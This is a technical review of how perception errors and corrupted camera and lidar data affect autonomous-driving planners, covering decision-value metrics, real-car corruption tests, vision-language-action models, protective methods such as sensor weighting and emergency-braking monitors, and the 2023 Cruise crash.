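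Li and Yang's own measure, TIP, is based on how the planner compares its options. It assumes the planner gives every action a utility and picks the action with the highest. In their example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road, and a cone stands 2 to 3 m left of the centre. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the car's way and 0 otherwise, while hard braking always has −5. With the cone's true position, driving on is better by 5. If the detector places the cone 0 to 1 m left of the centre, a 2 m error, braking is better by 5. If it places the cone 2 to 3 m right of the centre, a 5 m error, driving on is still better by 5.

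TIP splits each error into a part that changes how the planner's candidate plans compare and a part that does not. It needs a planner with explicit utilities, which pure imitation planners lack, and its results are only as good as those utilities.

### When better detection leads to a worse plan

Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether a better detector leads to better driving decisions. They ran the same detector on each camera image twice, at a resolution of 320 pixels and at 640, and gave both object lists to the same planner. The decision value of the higher resolution is

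*V* = loss of the plan made from the 320-pixel list − loss of the plan made from the 640-pixel list.

A loss measures how bad a plan is in the true scene. For nuPlan, it penalises collisions and too little clearance. The researchers call a frame affected if *V* is not zero. The plan changed in every affected frame, but frames where the plan changed and the loss stayed the same are not counted, so the figures below understate how often the plan changed.

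| Planner and data | Frames | Affected | Worse, among affected | Total loss removed by using 640 pixels everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, nuPlan | 1,440 | 45 | 44% | 9.8% |
| IDM, nuPlan | 1,440 | 5 | 40% | 1.4% |
| PDM-Closed, NAVSIM | 12,146 | – | 62% | 1.3% (−0.8 to 3.3) |
| Braking controller, nuScenes | 34,149 | 2,893 | 47% | 1.1% (−18.3 to 17.4) |

On nuPlan, the higher resolution affected PDM-Closed in 3% of frames, making the plan worse in 20 and better in 25. The improvements outweighed the harm, so the total loss fell by almost 10%. On NAVSIM, where the loss is one minus the benchmark's score, most of the affected plans got worse, and the total loss did not change reliably.

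The detailed evidence on causes comes from the braking controller, which chooses between keeping its speed, slowing down and braking hard. At the higher resolution, the detector finds objects it had missed but also reports new ghosts (objects that aren't there). On 85 nuScenes scenes, a new ghost that the controller reacted to appeared in 76% of the frames that got worse and 29% of those that got better. The detector recovered an object that the controller needed in 6% of the frames that got worse and 62% of those that got better. For this comparison, the researchers gave the correctly detected objects their true positions.

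Errors in estimated position add to the problem. In one frame, a bus was detected at the higher resolution but not at the lower one. The bus was outside the car's path, but its estimated position was in the path, so the controller braked hard.

Ghost objects do not always cause most of the harm. Unnecessary braking accounted for most of it in the smaller sets of scenes, but when the researchers extended the test to all 850 scenes, too little braking accounted for 60%. Raising the confidence threshold at 640 pixels, so that the detector reported no more objects than at 320, did not solve the problem. On the 85 scenes, 38.5% of the affected frames got worse, compared with 35.5% at the original threshold.

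Any change of detector probably causes some of this harm. Pham Cong and Luong tested two pairs of detectors that find nearly the same share of objects, and swapping one for the other made 46% and 52% of the affected frames worse. Switching to each of three clearly better detectors made 41 to 44% worse. When a planner with a few fixed responses is close to the boundary between two of them, a small difference in the object list can change which one it chooses, and some of those changes are for the worse.

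The study also tested how well PKL and TIP identify the frames where the higher resolution helps. The researchers allowed the higher resolution on at most 20% of the frames from the 85 scenes and compared ways of choosing those frames. A score of 1 means as much benefit as a perfect choice. The learned planner in the table is the network inside PKL.

| How the frames were chosen | Braking controller | Learned planner, judged by the human's path | Learned planner, judged by its own plan from the true list |
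|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| By PKL | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| By TIP | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| By a risk-weighted detection score | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

PKL and TIP do very well in the last column, but for PKL this is largely by construction, because the same network supplies both the score and the plan. The same planner benefits less than half as much from them when judged by where the human drove. For the braking controller, neither was clearly better than a random choice, and a detection score that weights errors by risk did much better. An error that matters to one planner may not matter to another. In 40 of the 79 frames that affected both the braking controller and the learned planner, the higher resolution helped one and harmed the other.

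These results all concern single decisions. The researchers also let PDM-Closed drive on for 8 seconds in nuPlan and found 70 cases in which the resolution changed the safety loss over the whole drive. The change matched the direction of the single-frame result in 57% of these cases (95% interval 41 to 73%), which is not clearly better than chance.

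## What corrupted cameras and lidar do to driving

Testers can evaluate end-to-end models as well as modular systems by corrupting the camera images or lidar scans instead of the object list. In a modular system, this tests the perception software and the planner together.

### How testers corrupt sensor data

Most simulated image corruptions use simple arithmetic. A program imitates sensor noise by adding a random number to each pixel, and darkness by multiplying every pixel by a number such as 0.4. Fog hides distant things more than near ones, so a good imitation fades each pixel towards grey according to its distance. *PriorEye* (2026) instead lays transparent pictures of real lens dirt, such as fingerprints, over the images.

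Lidar works by sending out laser pulses, and each reflection gives one point. Fog weakens the light exponentially with distance. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, turn this into a rule in which a point at distance *d* survives with probability

*P*(*d*) = exp(−*αd*),

where *α* sets the severity. The program deletes the points that do not survive. It also adds false points close to the car, because droplets in real fog reflect some of the light straight back.

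Suppose *α* is 0.02 per metre and a parked car 10 m away returns 400 lidar points in clear air. In fog, about 82% of them remain, or 327. At 50 m, the car returns only about 16 points in clear air, because the laser beams spread out, and about 6 in fog. If the perception software needs 10 points to recognise an object, the fog prevents it from recognising the car at 50 m but not at 10 m.

More detailed simulations of how light scatters are often too slow to use in a moving car. Two snow simulations averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan on the researchers' test car, where a new scan arrived every 0.2 seconds. The fog rule took 1.7 milliseconds, but it may be harsher than real fog. The perception software kept 77% of its detections under the rule, averaged over the severity levels, compared with 88% and 95% under two detailed fog simulations. The researchers did not compare any of the three with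 real fog.

### 72 corruptions on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 corruptions, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. They applied the corruptions to a 128-second recording, checked whether they ran fast enough for live data on the car's computer, and then used them on a full-size Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h. The test site was a 450 m public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane.

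The camera and lidar tests used different driving systems. In the camera tests, a small neural network turned each image directly into a steering angle. It did not control the speed, so it could not slow down when the images got worse. In the lidar tests, software grouped nearby points into objects, and a planner with a map steered around them.

In the street tests, the researchers started each corruption at its highest severity and moved to milder levels if the car failed. They left out five camera corruptions, including fog and rain, and 11 lidar corruptions because these were too slow to use.

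The steering network's error on recorded images was a poor guide to what happened on the street. The table gives its root mean squared error in steering-wheel angle on those images, at the corruption severity where the error was largest.

| Camera corruption | Error on the recording | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 79° | Finished at the highest severity |
| Histogram equalisation (evens out contrast) | 65° | Finished at the highest severity, with very jerky steering |
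| Outlines of objects only | 52° | Finished at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression | 49° | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Glass blur | 41° | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteered at the highest severity |
| High-pass filter (keeps only fine detail) | 18° | Collided at the highest severity |

Tests on the recording did reveal some of the worst corruptions. Artificial snowflakes caused the largest error on the recording, 138°, and on the street they made the steering swing so much that the car could not start properly at four of the five severities.

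An average error over a recording does not show where the errors occur. A wrong steering angle matters more in a bend beside parked cars than on an open stretch, and the failures on the street clustered in a few places, mostly at the start and around the middle of the route. Steering errors also compound when the car drives itself, which a recording cannot show.

The lidar results were similar. The table shows the share of the original detections that the perception software kept on the recording, averaged over severity levels. Two of the corruptions both thin out the lidar points but come from different software libraries, 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt.

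| Lidar corruption | Detections kept | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Thinned points (MultiCorrupt) | 74% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Collided at two of three severities |
| Random noise on the points of detected objects | 94% | Collided at all three severities |
| Scattered outliers | 96% | Failed at all three severities |
| Thinned points (3D-Corruptions-AD) | 97% | Collided at two of three severities |

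The researchers saw vehicles disappear from the detections for a few frames and then reappear. They suspect that even these brief gaps were enough to cause collisions. This fits the earlier tests of Apollo, in which the length of the gaps mattered more than the detection rate.

The corruption software also delayed the scans. Adding noise to the detected objects took 109 milliseconds on average, and the car travels 0.6 m in that time. The delay is probably not the main cause of those collisions, because cutting out parts of the scan took slightly longer (114 milliseconds) and the car still finished the route.

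Across all the settings tested on the street, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56 for the camera network, and the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 for lidar. A value of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the settings in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Recordings can therefore help researchers choose which corruptions to try first, but they can't establish that a corruption is harmless.

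These results come from one street, one simple steering network and one small lidar stack. The network was trained on the same street, though in a different season. Most settings had only one run, and some outcomes in these tables might change in a second run, as they did in Gao and colleagues' simulations.

### Training on corrupted images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the steering network on its original images plus one corrupted copy of each, with the corruption and severity chosen at random. They then drove the full street under real disturbances three times per condition.

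| Condition | Original network, runs finished | Retrained network, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a large gain from training on corruptions that often look nothing like real mud or glare. But the retrained network also kept about 14% closer to the reference path in normal conditions, so part of the gain may come from the additional training alone. The researchers did not test a network trained for longer on clean images, and they did not retrain any part of the lidar stack.

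### A model that explains its plans

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested a much larger model, Alpamayo R1. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces both text and a driving plan. Like the related Alpamayo models in ReactBench-AD, it gives a reason for its plan, such as keeping its distance because there is a vehicle ahead.

The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with the original images and then under eight corruptions. The table gives the average distance between the model's 6.4-second plan and the path the human drove, and the share of scenes in which the explanation's wording changed. The noise figures are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale.

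| Corruption | Distance from the human's path | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise 10 | 2.01 m | 18% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 17% |
| Too bright | 2.06 m | 32% |
| Too dark | 2.06 m | 39% |
| Noise 30 | 2.07 m | 35% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 34% |
| Noise 50 | 2.16 m | 45% |
| Noise 70 | 2.30 m | 53% |

The loss under noise is close to linear, at about 0.05 m for every 10 units of noise (*R*² = 0.957). However, this fit uses only four noise levels, and the increase in loss from one level to the next grows from 0.06 m to 0.09 m and then 0.14 m. Noise beyond 70 may therefore cause a larger loss than the fit predicts.

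The model's performance dropped most in scenes with stop signals and in scenes with a vehicle to follow. With clean images, the model was most accurate at following a vehicle, probably because it relies heavily on seeing the vehicle ahead.

The main finding is that corruptions moved the plan about five times as far when the wording of the explanation also changed. The plan moved an average of 21.8 m from the plan for the clean images when the wording changed, and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. These distances combine all 64 points of a plan into one number, and come to roughly 2.7 m and 0.5 m per point.

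A changed explanation usually comes with a different plan, but that plan is not always worse. The weakest noise changed 18% of the explanations and barely increased the distance from the human's path. Darkness changed 39% of them and added only 0.05 m to that distance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that the link between explanation and plan is a correlation, since the same damaged image features may affect both.

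They tested whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm. It caught 65% of the plans that had moved by more than 5 m on their measure, and gave a false alarm for 10% of the rest. The alarm compares the explanation for the corrupted images with the one for clean versions of the same images, which a car on the road does not have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this. The text alone gives no warning, because the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were corrupted.

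Cleaning up the images did not help much either. The best of six standard treatments, five smoothing filters and JPEG compression, reduced the average movement of the plan from about 22.1 m to 21.4 m, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The treatments reduced the movement by 9.8 m in scenes where it had been very large and increased it by 7.9 m where it had been small. Some of that pattern would probably appear in any second run, because extreme values tend to fall back towards the average.

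The test was open-loop, so it did not measure collisions. The model also takes 8 to 15 seconds to produce each plan on a data-centre processor, so this version could not drive a car in real time.

### Distance error against collision rate

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured both distance error and collisions in *RoboDriveVLM*, although their test was also open-loop. They counted a collision when the planned path overlapped something in the recording. They corrupted 5,689 nuScenes frames in six ways, each at three severities, and damaged the lidar scans to match the images, except for darkness, which does not affect lidar.

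The researchers' own model, RoboDriveVLM, uses cameras, lidar and radar. UniAD, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA use only cameras. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are built on language models, and the researchers reproduced both planners from published descriptions. The table gives the distance error and collision rate, averaged over the severities. The adapted version of RoboDriveVLM first adjusted to each corruption using 32 unlabelled samples of the test data.

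| Model | Clean | Darkness | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m, 0.13% | 0.84 m, 0.35% | 0.81 m, 0.56% | 1.18 m, 1.18% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m, 0.29% | 0.85 m, 0.50% | 0.81 m, 0.44% | 0.77 m, 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m, 0.58% | 1.09 m, 0.55% | 1.08 m, 0.57% | 1.09 m, 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.57 m, 0.25% | 0.41 m, 0.17% | 0.40 m, 0.16% |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.50 m, 0.19% | 0.44 m, 0.14% | 0.42 m, 0.14% |

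In fog, UniAD's distance error rose by less than a quarter, but its collision rate more than quadrupled. Its distance error was slightly lower in fog than in darkness, but its collision rate was clearly higher. OpenEMMA's distance error rose under every corruption while its collision rate stayed level or fell, partly because it already collided so often when given clean images. The reported ratio of corrupted to clean performance therefore makes OpenEMMA look more robust than it is. Adaptation slightly increased RoboDriveVLM's distance error in fog and motion blur but lowered its collision rate.

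The collision rates are based on few collisions. UniAD's 0.13% on clean images is about 7 of the 5,689 frames, and the gap between 0.17% and 0.14% in fog is about 5 of 17,067. Counts this low make the small gains from adaptation unconvincing, though the large jumps for UniAD are still convincing.

RoboDriveVLM's performance loss in darkness came almost entirely from the highest severity level. Its distance error was 0.39 m at the mildest level, 0.40 m at the middle one and 0.91 m at the highest, so the 0.57 m average isn't close to the error at any level. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, by contrast, found a steady loss under noise.

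Distance error can also stay low on corrupted images because a planner barely uses the images and mostly extends the car's recent motion, as Cheng and colleagues' planner probably did. In a robustness test in *FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), corrupted images lowered the detection score of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, from 0.588 to 0.555 but raised its distance error only from 0.58 to 0.60 m.

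He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested how much a driving model depends on its images by replacing them with random noise, removing them, or shuffling their parts. The model still received the car's speed and its motion over the past 3 seconds. The model's dependence on the images differed between an open-loop test on nuScenes and a closed-loop crash test, and they conclude that the usual tests give only a partial view of how much a model depends on images.

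The choice of measure also affects how effective a remedy appears. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let models adjust a small share of their parameters while running on corrupted recordings. On average, this recovered 36% of the lost distance accuracy on nuScenes but only 9% of the lost NAVSIM score, which takes collisions and progress into account.

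### Why the rankings do not transfer

The studies disagree about which corruptions are dangerous.

| System and test | Among the most harmful | Among the least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Steering network, real street | Snowflakes | Gaussian noise (finished at the highest severity) |
| Alpamayo R1, recordings | Strong Gaussian noise | Darkness |
| UniAD, recordings | Motion blur | Darkness (fewest collisions) |
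| RoboDriveVLM, recordings | Darkness | Motion blur |

UniAD and RoboDriveVLM have nearly opposite weaknesses even though they were tested on the same corrupted images. RoboDriveVLM also has lidar and radar, which probably helped it under motion blur, but an undamaged lidar did not protect it in the dark. A second sensor helps only if the network relies on it when the first one fails. Some designs therefore give less weight to a degraded sensor, as in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026).

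Severity levels do not match between studies. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also use *α* for fog density and set it to 0.3 for light haze, with a visibility of about 500 m. In the lidar rule, an *α* of 0.3 per metre would delete 95% of the points only 10 m away. Liao and colleagues' thickest lidar fog corresponds to a visibility of roughly 50 m, half that of the "dense" fog in *Lost in Fog*. Even the two thinning corruptions on the real car gave opposite results, although they have the same purpose.

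Software cannot easily put the corruptions on a common scale either. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 camera corruptions at increasing levels of severity and includes a baseline model that estimates how badly each image is damaged. The estimates followed the true severity well for underexposure and motion blur, but hardly at all for JPEG compression, the corruption that made the real car oversteer.

The systems also fail in different ways. The steering network received only images, so any damage to them directly affected its steering, and it failed when the car left its path or hit something. Alpamayo R1 also received data on the car's past motion, and it could lose track of the vehicle ahead while still planning a path close to the human's. In a test on recorded driving, that mistake adds a few centimetres to the average distance between the two paths, but on a road it could cause a rear-end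 collision.

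## Methods that protect the planner from wrong inputs

The first defence against wrong inputs is to give a damaged sensor less weight. Later defences include planning for several possible scenes, training on faulty input, proving limits on the effect of errors, and adding a separate system that brakes the car. All of these miss some errors, and most make the car drive more slowly or stop more often.

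### Giving less weight to a damaged sensor

Mud on a lens spoils one patch of the image and leaves the rest usable. Switching off the whole camera wastes good information, and keeping it passes the damage on. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* describes a method that weights each patch separately:

1. During training, a program damages the camera images in one of eight ways or the lidar scans in one of five. It records the damage at each point as a number *M* from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).
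2. One network per sensor learns to estimate a variance *V*, which measures how unreliable its output is at each point. The training target is the variance for clean input times exp(*αM*). With *α* = 3, a destroyed point should get about 20 times the clean variance.
3. Before combining the sensors, the system multiplies the information from each patch by *t* × exp(−*ηV*), where *η* is a learned constant and *t* is the sensor's overall share.

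If *η* is 0.3, a clean patch with a variance of 1 keeps 74% of its strength, and a muddy one with a variance of 10 keeps 5%. The two sensors' shares add up to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15. The shares depend on the variance in each sensor's better patches, so a little mud barely changes them.

When the researchers damaged only the lidar, its average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01 as the damage rose to 90%, and the camera's weight rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Camera damage had a much weaker effect. The weight of a badly damaged camera fell only to 0.38, still slightly above the intact lidar's 0.34. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose because the lidar's estimated variance grew faster.

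The closed-loop test used 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, and the fault stayed the same throughout each route. The table gives the Driving Score. TransFuser also learns how to combine the sensors, but its weights do not depend on damage.

| Method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided weights | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

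The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across the three runs, so the smallest gain over TransFuser, 8.5 points, is the least certain. The method also completed more of each route (91% against 85% with a damaged camera). The comparison had no runs with clean sensors.

The test used new routes, new random seeds and some new severities, but the network had already seen all 13 kinds of damage in training. A separate test blanked out random points or ellipses, which came closer to new faults. With about half the data from both sensors destroyed, the typical error of the planned path was 1.3 m without the weights and 0.3 m with them. Part of that gap probably arises because the network was trained only with the weights.

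The method barely detected shifted colours, which raised the estimated variance by a factor of only 1.1. It also cannot find usable patches when a sensor's signal disappears completely. Because it learns to recognise damage, it probably gives full weight to a clear image that it misinterprets, such as a person on an advertising poster.

### Planning for several possible scenes

Even when two sensors are weighted well, they measure positions with some error. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) presents a planner that identifies which measurement errors could cause a crash and acts to avoid it. The planner drives through a four-way junction while one other vehicle approaches, and its sensor reports that vehicle's position and speed with random errors.

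When IDM drove the car, about 800 million simulations, run over three weeks, produced only about 5,000 crashes. The researchers therefore trained a diffusion model to generate error sequences that lead to a crash from a given situation. The full model takes 25 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences, and a compressed version takes 0.28 seconds.

While the car is still some way from the junction, each planning cycle has three steps:

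1. The compressed model generates 200 error sequences, and a simulator plays out the drive that would follow from each.
2. The planner keeps the 40 drives in which the vehicles come closest to each other.
3. It picks the accelerations that maximise the smallest distance to the other vehicle, over all 40 drives and all future moments.

The model has no training data close to the junction, so the planner turns each of its last 40 drives into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the other vehicle's position. The sensor's reading supplies a 41st belief. The planner updates every belief as time passes, draws possible positions from each, and drops those more than two lane widths from the latest measurement. It then uses IDM to compute an acceleration for each remaining position and applies the lowest. If the computed accelerations are −3, −1 and +0.5 m/s², the car brakes at 3 m/s².

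In 130,000 simulations each, this planner had 11 collisions and IDM had 29, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). The absolute rates are hard to interpret because IDM crashed about 35 times as often here as in the 800 million earlier simulations.

The time limit was too tight for the test to show how much progress the new planner loses by being more cautious. The new planner failed to reach its destination in time in 85.6% of runs, and IDM failed in 86.7%.

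The planner assumes that there is one other vehicle, that this vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and that the sensor always detects it. The planner therefore has no protection if the sensor misses a vehicle. It also tends to discard beliefs close to the truth when a measurement is off by more than two lane widths.

### Deriving a safety margin

A planner that applies the lowest acceleration gives unlikely positions as much influence as likely ones. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a collision to at most *δ*.

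Suppose a car passes a parked van and measures a sideways gap *g*. The true gap is *g* + *e*, where the error *e* follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The car hits the van if *e* is below −*g*, which has the probability Φ(−*g*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Requiring Φ(−*g*/*σ*) ≤ *δ* and solving for *g* gives

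*g* ≥ *zσ*, with *z* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *δ*).

The constraint on a probability has become a fixed distance that the planner can add to every obstacle.

| Accepted probability | *z* | Margin for *σ* = 0.2 m | Margin for *σ* = 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.47 m | 0.93 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.62 m | 1.24 m |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.95 m | 1.90 m |

A car 1.9 m wide that drives between two rows of parked vehicles, with an allowed collision probability of 0.1% on each side, needs a passage 3.1 m wide if the standard deviation *σ* of the measurement error is 0.2 m, and 4.4 m wide if *σ* is 0.4 m. In a 3.5 m passage, this doubling of the error makes the car stop.

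The result also depends heavily on the assumption that measurement errors are normally distributed. If one measurement in 100 has a much larger error than the others, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the 0.62 m margin fails in 0.37% of cases instead of 0.1%. The 0.95 m margin fails about once in 600 cases instead of once in a million.

Kibalov and Shipitko (2020), in *Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty*, use many weighted guesses about the car's own position. Their method does not assume normally distributed errors, which they point out are rare. For each possible speed limit, it predicts the car's path, shifts that path to every guess and adds up the weights of the guesses whose shifted path hits something. The car then drives at the highest speed for which this sum stays below a threshold.

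On a car-like robot with a top speed of 4 m/s, the method cut the speed sharply near walls, before turns and narrow openings, and wherever the robot's position estimate was uncertain. If the uncertainty is high enough, the robot stops until the estimate improves. The tests included only stationary obstacles.

A chance constraint does not protect against an object the perception software missed, because there is no measured position to put a margin around.

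### Training on noisy input

A planner can also learn to cope with faulty input during training. This worked for the steering network on the Volkswagen but lowered UrbanDriver's scores. A planner that learns to rely less on its input also uses correct input less.

Planners can also gain this robustness without training on noisy data. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained planners by reinforcement learning on clean data and added noise only in the tests. The planners' input included 120 lidar-like distance readings with a range of 50 m. Some planners also received a second network's prediction of how many time steps remained until the car would hit something or leave the road.

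The researchers measured safety with a cost that rises by 2 for each collision or departure from the road. For a planner trained with the CPO algorithm, the average cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10 with fairly little noise. With the added prediction, it stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The researchers also compared the planners' steering and acceleration commands with errors of 1% and 10% of the range, or 0.5 and 5 m. The prediction made little difference to the spread of the commands at 1% error but greatly reduced it at 10%.

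The CPO planner made less progress in exchange for this robustness. On clean Waymo data, adding the prediction lowered the share of scenarios in which the planner reached its destination from 88% to 82%, and the average share of the route it completed from 74% to 60%. However, the prediction raised the success rate of the other four algorithms tested on this dataset. The second network takes 52 milliseconds per prediction, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 0.8 m.

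The benefit may not carry over to real faults. The second network reads the same noisy distances as the planner, so it adds no new information about the road. Independent errors in 120 readings also partly cancel out, but fog or dirt affects many neighbouring readings at once, and the researchers did not test such errors.

Neither approach can recover an object that is missing from the input. If a planner receives only current data, a road with an undetected car gives it the same input as an empty road. Training it to brake for the undetected car would also make it brake on empty roads.

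### What a stability proof guarantees

Tests and training cover only some of the possible sequences of errors. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove, for a simplified car, a limit on the average effect of all possible sequences.

In their example, the car follows a leader at a set distance. Its state *x* consists of the error in the gap and the difference in speed. The model is

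d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, *y* = *C*ᵢ*x* + *D*ᵢ*ω*, *u* = *K*ᵢ*y*.

The controller computes the acceleration *u* from the measurement *y*, which contains random noise *ω*. The perception software either detects the leader or misses it. The index *i* marks the current mode, which changes randomly as a Markov chain with fixed rates *q*ᵢⱼ.

Write *F*ᵢ = *A* + *BK*ᵢ*C*ᵢ for the behaviour of the whole loop in mode *i*. The average of |*x*|² eventually stays below a fixed bound if there are positive definite matrices *P*ᵢ such that, in every mode,

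*F*ᵢᵀ*P*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ*F*ᵢ + (sum over *j* of *q*ᵢⱼ*P*ⱼ) < 0.

The quantity *x*ᵀ*P*ᵢ*x* acts like an energy. The condition makes this energy fall on average in both modes, even accounting for switches between them. Noise adds energy at a limited rate, so the average settles where this gain balances the decay.

In the first simulation, the car detected the car ahead (the leader) for an average of 2 seconds at a time, then missed it for 0.25 seconds, or 11% of the time overall. During a miss, the new controller only matches the leader's speed and doesn't try to change the gap. In the hardest simulation, the car missed the leader 43% of the time and the leader kept changing speed. The new controller still held the gap, but the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule-based controller and a learned controller all failed to.

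The proof does not rule out a collision, because it bounds only the average squared error. If that average is 1 m² and the intended gap is 5 m, the proof guarantees only that the error reaches 5 m at most 4% of the time (1/25). The true rate is probably far lower, but guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would take a gap of 32 m, which would slow the car's progress.

The proof also assumes linear motion, noise that averages zero, known switching rates and a car that still has the speed difference when it fails to detect the leader. It does not cover ghost objects or constant errors, such as a gap that always reads a metre too long. The linear model has no limit on acceleration. If the units are metres and seconds, the controller's first command in these simulations is about 20 m/s² when it detects the leader, roughly twice the acceleration of gravity. A real car could not carry out that command, so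 the proof would not apply to it at that moment.

### A separate monitor that brakes

If the main system still plans a dangerous path, an independent monitor can stop the car. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026), the monitor has its own small computer, control of the brakes and its own lidar, mounted low on the front of the car. From the main system, it receives only the planned path.

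The monitor computes the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over as it follows that path, up to the car's stopping distance. It ignores lidar points outside this strip, so parked cars beside the road don't cause alarms.

The shape of the monitored strip matters in tight turns. In simulations at speeds up to 30 km/h, a post stood at the outer edge of the car's path. With a simple parallelogram, the monitor detected the post too late and the car hit it in 36% of runs. A strip traced only by the car's rear corners missed the post in 58% of runs. With a strip covering the full area the car sweeps, the monitor always detected the post and the car always stopped in time.

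The monitor's first braking rule needs no speed estimate. The monitor brakes if an untracked object is in the strip for two scans in a row (the lidar makes ten per second), or at once if the object is very close and blocks enough of the strip. After three scans, the monitor has tracked the object well enough to use its speed. It then brakes once it has confirmed over several scans that the object will still be in the strip when the car arrives and that little time is left for braking.

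Pan and colleagues tested these rules on two kinds of simulated encounters, with 200,000 of each kind. The table excludes collisions that a prompt reaction would not have prevented.

| Encounter | Avoidable collisions | No braking command | Harmless encounters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 140,292 | 75 (0.05%) | 18 | 4 |
| Object crosses from the side | 34,663 | 8,387 (24.2%) | 71,497 | 799 (1.1%) |

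The 75 missed cases were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. Only 18 harmless encounters involved a braking vehicle ahead, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably in that situation.

The monitor gave no command in about a quarter of the avoidable collisions with crossing objects. A narrow object, such as a pedestrian, triggers the second rule only when it is already very close. The 75.8% success rate counts braking commands, not avoided crashes. Some commands probably came too late, because the reported average time between command and impact is 0.35 seconds and the simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to start working.

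Waiting for several scans causes many of these misses but also keeps false alarms low. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, a car that meets 50 such harmless crossings a day would make a needless emergency stop about every two days, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. The researchers accept the misses because they expect the main system to handle most crossing traffic first.

The monitor cannot detect anything beside or behind the car, and it has only one lidar, which fog or dirt can blind. It checks the planned path, so if the car drifts off that path, it checks the wrong strip of road. The simulations included only one object at a time.

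### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a self-driving company owned mostly by General Motors, gave its cars several ways to stop after a fault. A car with a moderate fault could pull over to the side. If the main driving system failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if the car knows where it is and what is around it.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Smart Cities Dive, a news site, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

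Cruise (2024) commissioned a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The car had detected the woman and correctly identified her as a pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and its self-checks showed no loss of driving ability just before the crash.

The critical errors came after the impact. According to Cruise's own summary, the car classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one, and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists a third error, the car's failure to detect where the woman was.

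Much of Exponent's analysis is redacted, and Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that the firm is known for working with defendants. Cruise's internal analysis identified the same causes, but it is not an independent check.

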